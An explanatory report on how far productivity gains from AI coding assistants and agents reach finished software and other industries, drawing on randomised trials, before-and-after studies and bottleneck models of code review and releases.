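# Do productivity gains from AI coding tools carry over to other industries?

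## What would have to carry over, and how productivity is measured

A coding assistant helps people write software. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub launched in June 2022, was the first to be widely used. Early versions completed the line a programmer was typing, while current ones carry out whole assignments, and programmers who use them produce much more code than before. But programmers are a small part of the workforce. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research, cites a study that puts computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of US employment. A gain limited to programmers would leave most people's work unchanged, and whether it can spread depends first on what causes it.

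### What the tool adds to the model

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps no record of earlier exchanges. Someone using one through a chat window has to paste in the code, copy out the answer, run it, and paste back any error message. A coding agent does these steps itself. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes such an agent as a model inside a *harness*, which consists of the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, and the software that manages what the model sees of the project and of its own earlier steps.

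Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without requesting a tool. In an example from *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its rival agent, an agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again.

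A coding agent can be simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a small agent built for teaching, whose central loop is 18 lines long. Its model could list files, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests and submit a finished change. With these tools it solved 8 of 10 modest maintenance tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 agents and found that every one that let the model choose its own steps supported reading, searching, editing and executing.

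The tool also has to fit into the worker's routine, and programmers' existing routine suited it. Programmers already kept their work in text files, recorded every change in a system that can reverse it, and had colleagues review changes before accepting them. Claude Code also saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can go back. Anthropic notes that these snapshots can't undo actions on outside databases or live services. Much work in other trades consists of actions that a snapshot can't undo, such as sending a letter or making a payment.

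Not every coding assistant has all of these parts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, sort them into three generations:

- **Autocomplete** suggests the next lines while the programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion and does all the checking.
- **An interactive agent** takes a described task and works on it in the programmer's own editor or terminal. It changes several files and runs tests while the programmer watches, approves and interrupts. These tools spread from early 2025.
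- **An autonomous agent** takes an assignment and works alone until it has finished. With GitHub's version, released in May 2025, a programmer assigns the agent a ticket as one would a colleague. The agent works on a machine in the cloud and submits a *pull request*, a bundle of changes that awaits somebody's review.

Claude Code and Codex can work in both agent modes, so the line between them depends mostly on how closely the programmer supervises.

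How well a model performs can depend heavily on its harness, meaning the tools and guidance around it. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model with different parts of its harness removed. Each of the 300 tasks asked it to write a rule that lets an analysis program spot a particular kind of security flaw, which is hard to do. The model solved 39.67% of the tasks with the full harness, 13.33% when it couldn't see the results of running its code, 8.33% without the library of written guidance, and 0.33% with a single reply and no tools. The written guidance therefore mattered at least as much as the feedback from running code. He and colleagues warn that the runs took place under somewhat different conditions, so the missing parts may not explain the whole of each gap. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large, however.

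Feedback from tests seems to matter less on easier work. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, had two commercial agents repair 200 known bugs and, in some attempts, barred them from running tests. This lowered the success rate by only 1.25 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. In more than half the cases, the agent needed only one edit. Most failed repairs had passed the tests the agent chose but failed the official ones. Feedback seems to help most where a first attempt is likely to be wrong and the test measures the right thing. The second condition is hard to meet outside software. It is therefore useful to distinguish *checkable work*, whose result somebody can test quickly and cheaply, as a programmer can test code by running it.

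The brand of harness matters less. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as running the same one twice. That may not hold for other kinds of work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three ways of organising the model's steps on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and found that one model's accuracy varied by as much as 28 points.

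### Three routes into other industries

The most obvious way for the gains to carry over is for firms to build similar tools for other trades, giving the model access to a retailer's orders or a clinic's notes instead of a code repository. Anthropic already offers the agent loop inside Claude Code as a kit for other developers' applications. Each trade still has to supply records a model can read, written know-how, and some way to tell a good result from a bad one. Developers have also focused less on other trades so far. The study of occupations that Imas cites matched 43 tests of AI agents to real jobs. Management accounted for 1.4% of the test material and legal work for 0.3%, though most of the work in both fields is digital.

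People can also use a coding agent, unchanged, for work other than software development. Anthropic presents Claude Code as suitable for anything a user can do from a command line, including writing documents and researching a topic. An accountant can ask the agent to reconcile two spreadsheets, and it will write and run a short program to do so, which the accountant may never look at. In Liu and Han's experiments, one model working in three coding harnesses completed 87% to 89% of 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks and 71% to 76% of 150 hard data-analysis tasks. A computer can mark the answers in both sets, so these tasks are among the easier kinds of office work to check.

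The third route is cheaper software, which doesn't require anyone outside the software industry to use AI. If programmers produce more per hour, software should become cheaper or better, and every industry that buys it benefits. Some firms that could never afford a custom program might now commission one or build it themselves. Unlike the other two routes, this one works only if the extra code ends up as finished software that somebody uses.

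### Task, output and hours

A *task-level gain* is the change in speed or quantity on one task, such as writing code or answering a customer. *Final output* is what the firm delivers to its users or customers, such as released software, resolved cases or sales. *Pass-through* is the share of the task-level gain that appears in final output. If programmers write 50% more code and their firm releases 10% more software, pass-through is one fifth.

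For whole firms and economies, statisticians use two other measures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, defines *labour productivity* as output, adjusted for inflation, divided by hours worked. *Total factor productivity* compares output with all inputs together. In the simplest version the inputs are labour and capital, and the growth rates are related like this:

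growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

An input's share is the fraction of the value of output that pays for it. Suppose capital's share is one third, and a firm's output rises by 4% while hours stay flat and capital grows by 6%. Labour productivity has risen by 4%. The extra capital accounts for 2 percentage points of that, so total factor productivity has risen by 2%.

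The distinction matters for the cheaper-software route because the Bureau counts software as capital. An insurer that installs much more software and settles more claims per hour will show higher labour productivity. Its total factor productivity may not change, since the software already counts as an input and the efficiency gain is counted in the industry that made it. But the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) points out that cloud computing makes it harder to separate investment from everyday purchases, and that statisticians lack good price indices for the changing quality of AI assets. If they miss a fall in the real price of software, they will understate how much of it firms are using.

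Two smaller conventions also keep some gains out of the statistics. The Bureau's measure for the business sector excludes general government and non-profit institutions that serve households, because estimates of their output are based mainly on staff pay. If a town hall handles permits twice as fast, the measure therefore does not change. Hours worked also include coffee breaks, so when a worker finishes a task early and takes a longer break, measured productivity stays the same even though the task took less time.

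### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Most jobs contain many tasks, and AI speeds up some of them. The others are *bottlenecks*, which limit how much faster the whole job can get. If one task fills 30% of the time in a job and AI doubles its speed, the job takes 85% as long as before (15% for that task and 70% for the rest). Output per hour rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or about 18%. Even if the task took no time at all, the job would still take 70% as long, so output per hour could rise by at most about 43% while the other tasks stay the same.

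If a task takes up a share *s* of working time and becomes *k* times as fast, output per hour rises by 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) − 1.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 60% | 43% | 117% | 150% |

Doubling the speed of 60% of a job gives the same gain as eliminating 30% of it. So a mediocre tool that helps with most of a worker's tasks can raise output more than an excellent one that helps with only a few. Pass-through also falls as a tool gets faster. In the 30% row, doubling the speed is a task-level gain of 100% and raises output by 18%, so pass-through is 18%. A tenfold speed-up is a task-level gain of 900% and raises output by 37%, so pass-through is about 4%. The firm is still better off with the faster tool, so low pass-through alone is not evidence that a tool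 has failed.

The calculation makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the other tasks take no longer than before, but somebody has to read what the AI wrote. If a 100-minute job loses 15 minutes of drafting and gains 10 of checking, output per hour rises by about 5%. The second is that the worker can move the saved time to the remaining steps, which often belong to someone else. As Imas puts it, a developer who codes twice as fast still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings, and if the reviewer was already busy all day, the extra code joins a queue and output may not rise at all. Demirer and colleagues formally model how each stage of software production depends on the next. But firms can reorganise by hiring reviewers, dropping a meeting, or extending AI to the step that holds everything up, and the 30% figure would then change.

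### What each kind of study can show

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign the AI tool to people or tasks at random. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck is due to the tool. This is the best evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only that tool, those tasks and those people. Imas notes that participants often receive training and instructions to use the tool, which many ordinary workers never get. A trial that times people writing a press release also doesn't show whether their employer would have earned more. Trials of AI tools also become outdated quickly, and Demirer and colleagues observe that most published estimates concern the early generations, autocomplete and chatbots.

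A *before-and-after comparison* follows people who took up a tool and compares the change in their work with the change among people who did not. It can cover far more workers over a longer time and follow their output all the way to release. Its weakness is that people choose when to adopt. A programmer may well sign up for an assistant in the week a big project starts, and the extra work on the project will then look like an effect of the assistant. Demirer and colleagues, who studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They took the matches from the same calendar week one year earlier, because someone who seemed to be a non-adopter in the current year might be using another AI tool privately. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check that the method does not find gains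 regardless of the tool. These precautions reduce the risk of error, but they can't rule out that adopters were about to speed up anyway.

A *self-report* is a worker's or manager's own estimate of how much AI has helped. Surveys are cheap, can reach every industry, and are a reasonable guide to who uses the tools and for what, but they are a poor guide to the size of the gain. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. According to Imas's summary, it had made them 19% slower. The trial was small and the tools are now old, so the slowdown does not measure the effect of current assistants, but the 39-point gap between the believed and measured effects is a reason to treat every survey figure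 with care. Company executives show a milder version of this gap. In a survey of nearly 750 of them that Imas also reviews, the productivity gains they perceived were well above those implied by their firms' revenues. Part of the difference may be that revenue takes time to catch up, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate that delay from overestimation.

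## How much coding tools speed up programmers

The best evidence on autocomplete comes from three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, which firms ran in 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt the tool. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results together in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers. The consulting firm Accenture followed in July 2023 with 320, and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers to use Copilot, in random order, that autumn. The main measure was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week.

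Across the 4,867 developers in the three experiments combined, using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The gain was probably real, but it could have been small or very large. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

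One reason for the imprecision is that many developers did not use the tool. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up, and in all three firms 30% to 40% never tried it. Comparing developers with and without access would therefore understate the tool's effect on its users. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in use. If access raises use by 40 percentage points and the group's average output by 10%, the estimated gain for a user is 25%. The division also magnifies any chance difference between the groups.

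Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect with a before-and-after comparison that ignored the random assignment. This gave 6% for the three firms together, compared with the randomised estimate of 26%, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The randomised estimates are noisy too, so some of the difference may be chance, but there is no reason to assume that before-and-after studies always overestimate the effect.

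It is unclear whether AI coding tools help newer or more experienced developers more. At Microsoft, newer staff seemed to gain more. Their output rose by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, compared with 8% to 13% among longer-serving staff, though these differences could be due to chance. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found the opposite in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the Python language and applied it to the work of about 100,000 US developers up to the end of 2024. Moving from no AI use to the US average, 29% of functions, was associated with 3.6% more *commits*, or saved changes to code. The whole increase came from senior developers, who made 6.2% more commits, perhaps because they spot mistakes in AI-written code faster.

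### METR's trial of early 2025

Counts of pull requests or commits can rise without any more work getting done. With AI, a programmer may write longer code for the same feature, or split one change into three. Researchers haven't settled on a better measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of the field, Wittig and Mailach (2026) identified 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a single study typically used five. They conclude that coding assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not yet allow a simple answer for every setting.

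The alternative is to set programmers a fixed task and time them. In an early laboratory trial of Copilot, Peng and colleagues found a 56% speed-up, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the METR trial, timed real work instead and found that developers believed they had sped up although they had slowed down.

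The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had contributed to these projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, each task was randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

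The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts. After correcting for this, Becker and colleagues estimate that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, developers using AI complete about 16% fewer tasks per hour.

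The recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They also sat idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI-written code. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

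- Developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The model lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The evidence for each cause is only suggestive, because 246 tasks are too few to split into many subgroups. Several of the five causes would be weaker or absent for someone starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues say that large speed-ups in those settings would be consistent with their results. Newer models and agents have since replaced the tools in the trial.

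The gap between felt and measured speed may persist with newer tools. The developers had forecast that AI would cut task times by 24%, and outsiders were even further off, with 34 economists predicting 39% on average and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. The tasks the developers expected to take long did tend to take long, so their error was about AI rather than estimating in general. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could have felt like less time, though the trial did not test this. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because knowing about the gap made them more cautious.

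### Why the follow-up trial could not settle the question

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In the trial, 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. An 18% time saving would mean about 22% more tasks per hour, but both intervals include no effect.

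METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they brought. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused, even though they would be paid and could choose the work themselves. If the developers who expect the most from AI also gain the most from it, their absence makes the measured average too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave reluctant developers less reason to take part.

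Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. If a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving on the remaining seven is only 14%.

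Several developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the most tedious of these tasks, the ones they finished were unusually quick, which made AI look less useful by comparison.

Agents also made working time harder to measure. A developer can give an agent a task, work on something else for an hour, and then check the result. If the developer counts the whole hour towards the first task, the record will show an hour for a task that took perhaps ten minutes of attention. Some developers also told METR that with AI they attempted different kinds of tasks or produced work of different quality, and comparing hours doesn't capture either difference.

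These problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates can be. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest AI users, whose gains would be most interesting to know. Based on its interviews, METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Control groups were already hard to keep in May 2023, when Microsoft ended its Copilot trial because developers in the control group were asking for the tool. Even if developers are willing to work without AI, comparing them with those who use it may now be misleading. A member of the METR team, in a reply reprinted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, points out that long use of AI could make people worse at programming without it. The measured speed-up would then grow even if the tools had not improved. That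 figure would be the right one for an employer deciding whether to cancel its subscriptions, but it would overstate how much more programmers produce than they did before AI.

### Estimates without an AI-free group

One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from the end of November, gave participants eight hours of active work to make a script for *fine-tuning* (further training an existing AI model) run faster. It randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

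Nobody in the study had to give up AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. However, the study measures only the difference between two models, not how long the work would have taken without either. It also covers a single task with an unusually clear measure of success, so an agent can try many changes and time each one. Still, the results suggest that estimates of what coding agents can do may go out of date within months.

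METR has also tried to estimate the speed-up from records of ordinary work. One of its researchers collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions, which seven members of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

Another language model, GPT-5, estimated the top number by reading a shortened version of each transcript and judging how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. For the bottom number, the researcher added up the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several agents were running. If someone spends 20 minutes directing three agents, and each does work that would have taken an experienced engineer an hour, the factor is nine.

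The seven averages ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR's researcher treats them as a soft upper bound on the real gain and thinks the true figures are substantially lower, mainly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, such tasks made up 3.5 of 8 pull requests and about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. A tool that is nice to have may be counted as saving ten hours of labour, though nobody would have spent ten hours on it.

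The estimates of time without AI are also likely to be too long. In a check against 34 human estimates, GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually higher. They were based on a generic engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have finished sooner. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated factor. The 2025 trial instead compared developers' estimates with measured times, and the estimates were too high.

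The transcripts also leave out the rest of the workday, where the usual bottlenecks apply. If a programmer codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four hours in meetings, the overall gain is only 2.5 times. The bound is "soft" because other uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot for help with a document, could in principle save even more time than using it to code, though METR's researcher doubts that they did for these seven people.

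The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Working in parallel may therefore explain much of the difference between a modest gain and a big one. METR's trials would have missed much of this benefit because they had developers do one task at a time. But the third or fourth parallel task may also be the least valuable, and the transcripts can't show whether it was worth doing.

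### Agents at Microsoft in 2026

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is the largest of these studies of recent agents, but it did not randomly assign engineers to use them. It used records from tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, when the company was rolling out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run in a terminal. The outcome was the number of *merged* pull requests, meaning changes that had become part of the project.

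In their main analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated how many pull requests engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January would have merged without it. Their statistical model predicted this group's output from that of coworkers who never used the tools. They fitted it to the 15 months before the rollout and used it to predict the next four months. The early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers applied the same method as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. It found a change of about −1%, close to the zero expected without a rollout.

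That check makes a statistical fluke unlikely, but the engineers chose when to start, and some may have started just before a busy period. The sample also includes only engineers who were already merging at least two pull requests a month. Despite these limitations, a gain of roughly a quarter is the most credible figure available for experienced professionals using the agents of early 2026. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent features in their editors, so this gain is in addition to any from those older tools, and the total effect of AI on their output is probably larger.

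The gain did not clearly fade. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a large initial gain that disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because the tools they studied are newer. They also note that the Cursor study measured whole projects, where later, less keen users can lower the average.

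A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks without any, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. The 50% difference can't be taken as the effect of daily use, because an engineer who has a week free of meetings will both use the agent more often and finish more code, whatever the agent contributes. The comparison of the two tools calls for the same caution. Copilot CLI was associated with a 25% increase and Claude Code with 11%, but nobody assigned engineers to one or the other, and the researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot.

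Junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than mid-level staff, so experience again had no simple effect. Staff in their first year had an especially large gain, perhaps partly because they were still learning the job.

A merged pull request is closer to a finished product than a line of code is, but it still isn't something customers buy. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) find that gains in coding only partly carry over to software output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar gap between the code developers write and the software they release.

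## How much of the extra code becomes software that people use

Code goes through several stages before a customer can use it. A programmer writes lines of code in files, saves related changes as commits, and submits the commits for a finished task as a pull request for colleagues to review. Each project has its own *repository*, which holds its code and history. From time to time, the team packages the project as a *release* for users to install, with a version number and a list of changes. Adding prices in euros to a shopping app, for example, might take 200 lines of code in five files, saved in four commits and submitted as one pull request. The change might then wait a month for the next release.

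Demirer and colleagues (May 2026) measured the gain at each of these stages in a matched comparison of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting is over.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
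| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

With all the tools combined, commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, so about one sixth of the gain in commits reaches releases. The gain shrinks even more between lines of code and commits, but that drop is harder to interpret because agents tend to write wordier code. Wordiness can't explain the drop from commits to releases, since a release counts once however long its code is. Smaller commits don't explain it either, because the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

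The combined figures are sums of separate estimates for different groups of people. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so the study did not follow one group from no AI to all three kinds of tool. The 30% figure for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves, though their code may well help teams publish sooner.

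The release estimates are the least certain in the table. They cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about a quarter of the autocomplete group. They also vary widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but by only about 1% among users of GitHub's interactive agent and not at all among Codex users. This variation may reflect differences between the tools or between the developers who chose them.

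Demirer and colleagues looked at coding tools without AI, and their results suggest that the timing of adoption explains little of the gain from AI tools. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting increase in commits. Those who started using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, but even if all of it came from developers adopting new tools when they were already busy, a similar bias would explain only about a fifth of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

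### A model of the bottleneck

The simple bottleneck arithmetic for a single job treats the other tasks as fixed. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output, such as pull requests awaiting review, with effort at the current stage, such as reviewers' time.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is 0.25 and one input's price falls by 10% relative to the other's, a firm will increase the ratio of that input to the other by only about 2.5%. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra wheels alone produce no more bicycles. When the elasticity is high, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

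Suppose the input from the previous stage grows by a factor *A*, while effort at the current stage stays the same. Output at the current stage then grows by the factor

[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate is about 0.25, so *ρ* is about −3. The weight *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when the input from the previous stage rises by 1%.

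For example, if the two inputs have equal weight (*θ* = 0.5) and the amount of code doubles, *A*^*ρ* is 2^−3, or 0.125, and the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so output rises by 21%. If the amount of code grows without limit, *A*^*ρ* approaches zero and the expression in brackets approaches 0.5. Output then approaches 1.26 times its original level, a gain of 26%, most of which comes from the first doubling.

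With equal weights, that ceiling is 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, 100% at 0.5 and 700% at 0.75. There is no ceiling at 1 or above. A moderate error in the estimated elasticity would therefore greatly change the long-run outlook.

Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity and the weight to match the results for autocomplete, because it speeds up only the first stage, writing lines. The best-fitting weight was about 0.75. With these values, a 228% increase in lines should lead to increases of about 55% in files (51% was measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). The match is good but not strong evidence for the model, because two adjustable numbers had to fit only five results. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the elasticity as suggestive.

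If the fitted values are roughly right, however, further increases in coding speed would add almost no releases by themselves. Even an unlimited supply of lines would raise releases by only a little over 9%, about what the model predicts for autocomplete. Interactive agents were associated with a 20% increase, so they probably help with later stages too. The measured gains in files, commits and pull requests also suggest this, because they were about three times what the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines.

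The model also assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. A firm with much more new code could instead move programmers to reviewing and releasing it, as Demirer recommends in MIT Sloan's article. In the model, an agent's output has no value until a person reviews it. If agents became reliable enough for a team to skip that review, the ceiling would rise or disappear.

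### More apps, but no more use

A release doesn't benefit anyone until people use it, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces up to May 2026. In Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser add-ons in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. On Google Play, monthly new apps had fallen for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. Additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate.

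For the first three marketplaces, the researchers also totaled the use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings in Apple's store and installations in Google Play and Chrome's store. Total use stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google Play and fell for Chrome, where it had already been falling, so the same amount of use or less was spread across more apps. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome add-ons with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

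One explanation is that many of the additional apps are poor. AI makes it easy to publish an app that nobody would have bothered to finish before, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and find out what users want. Another is that users aren't finding the good new apps, since people's attention and the number of top places in search results haven't grown with the number of apps. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

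Total use is also an imperfect measure of value. Someone who switches to a better calendar app benefits, but the number of calendar users stays the same. Demirer and colleagues reply that if the new apps suited people better, more of them would reach at least a small audience, and fewer did. That is a good argument against large benefits for the general public, but a weaker one for software with very few intended users. A stock-keeping app for one warehouse may save its eight users hours a week and never receive a rating. Agents had also been in wide use for little more than a year, and a new app can take longer than that to catch on.

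### Inside firms, code waits for review

Most professional programmers work on software that never appears in an app store. Chen and Stratton (August 2026) studied such work at 718 firms, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track what their engineering teams do. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026 and cover about 300 million events, such as commits, meetings and completed assignments.

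Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had just adopted AI tools with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that when a firm adopted the tools often depended on how long legal and security checks took, which has little to do with how fast the firm was about to grow. That makes the comparison more convincing than one between programmers who each chose when to start, though a firm expecting a busy year might also hurry its checks.

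After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. For the older autocomplete and chat tools, the figures were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved *issues*. An issue is an entry in a firm's task list, such as a fault to repair or a feature to add, and it counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product. Resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the change could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Completed *epics*, which are whole features or projects made up of many issues, also showed no clear increase.

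At most, about half of the 23% gain in pull requests reached finished work, and possibly none of it did. Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become bigger, since counting them would then miss some of the gain. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average. Firms did not clearly use the gain to save on staff either. Total employment did not change measurably, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible, so some firms may have produced the same software with fewer engineers.

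Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Longer reviews compound the effect of having more pull requests. Suppose a team reviews 100 pull requests a month at 30 minutes each, or 50 hours in all. If the number of pull requests grows by 23% and each review takes 10% longer, the team needs almost 68 hours, about 35% more. Unless the team finds those extra hours, finished code waits for review.

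*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a medium-sized maker of business software whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, its active developers were submitting an average of 44 pull requests a month each, up from 21. He and colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI. They can't tell how much of the rest also came from AI, because it reached everyone at the same time.

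The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with automated review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance.

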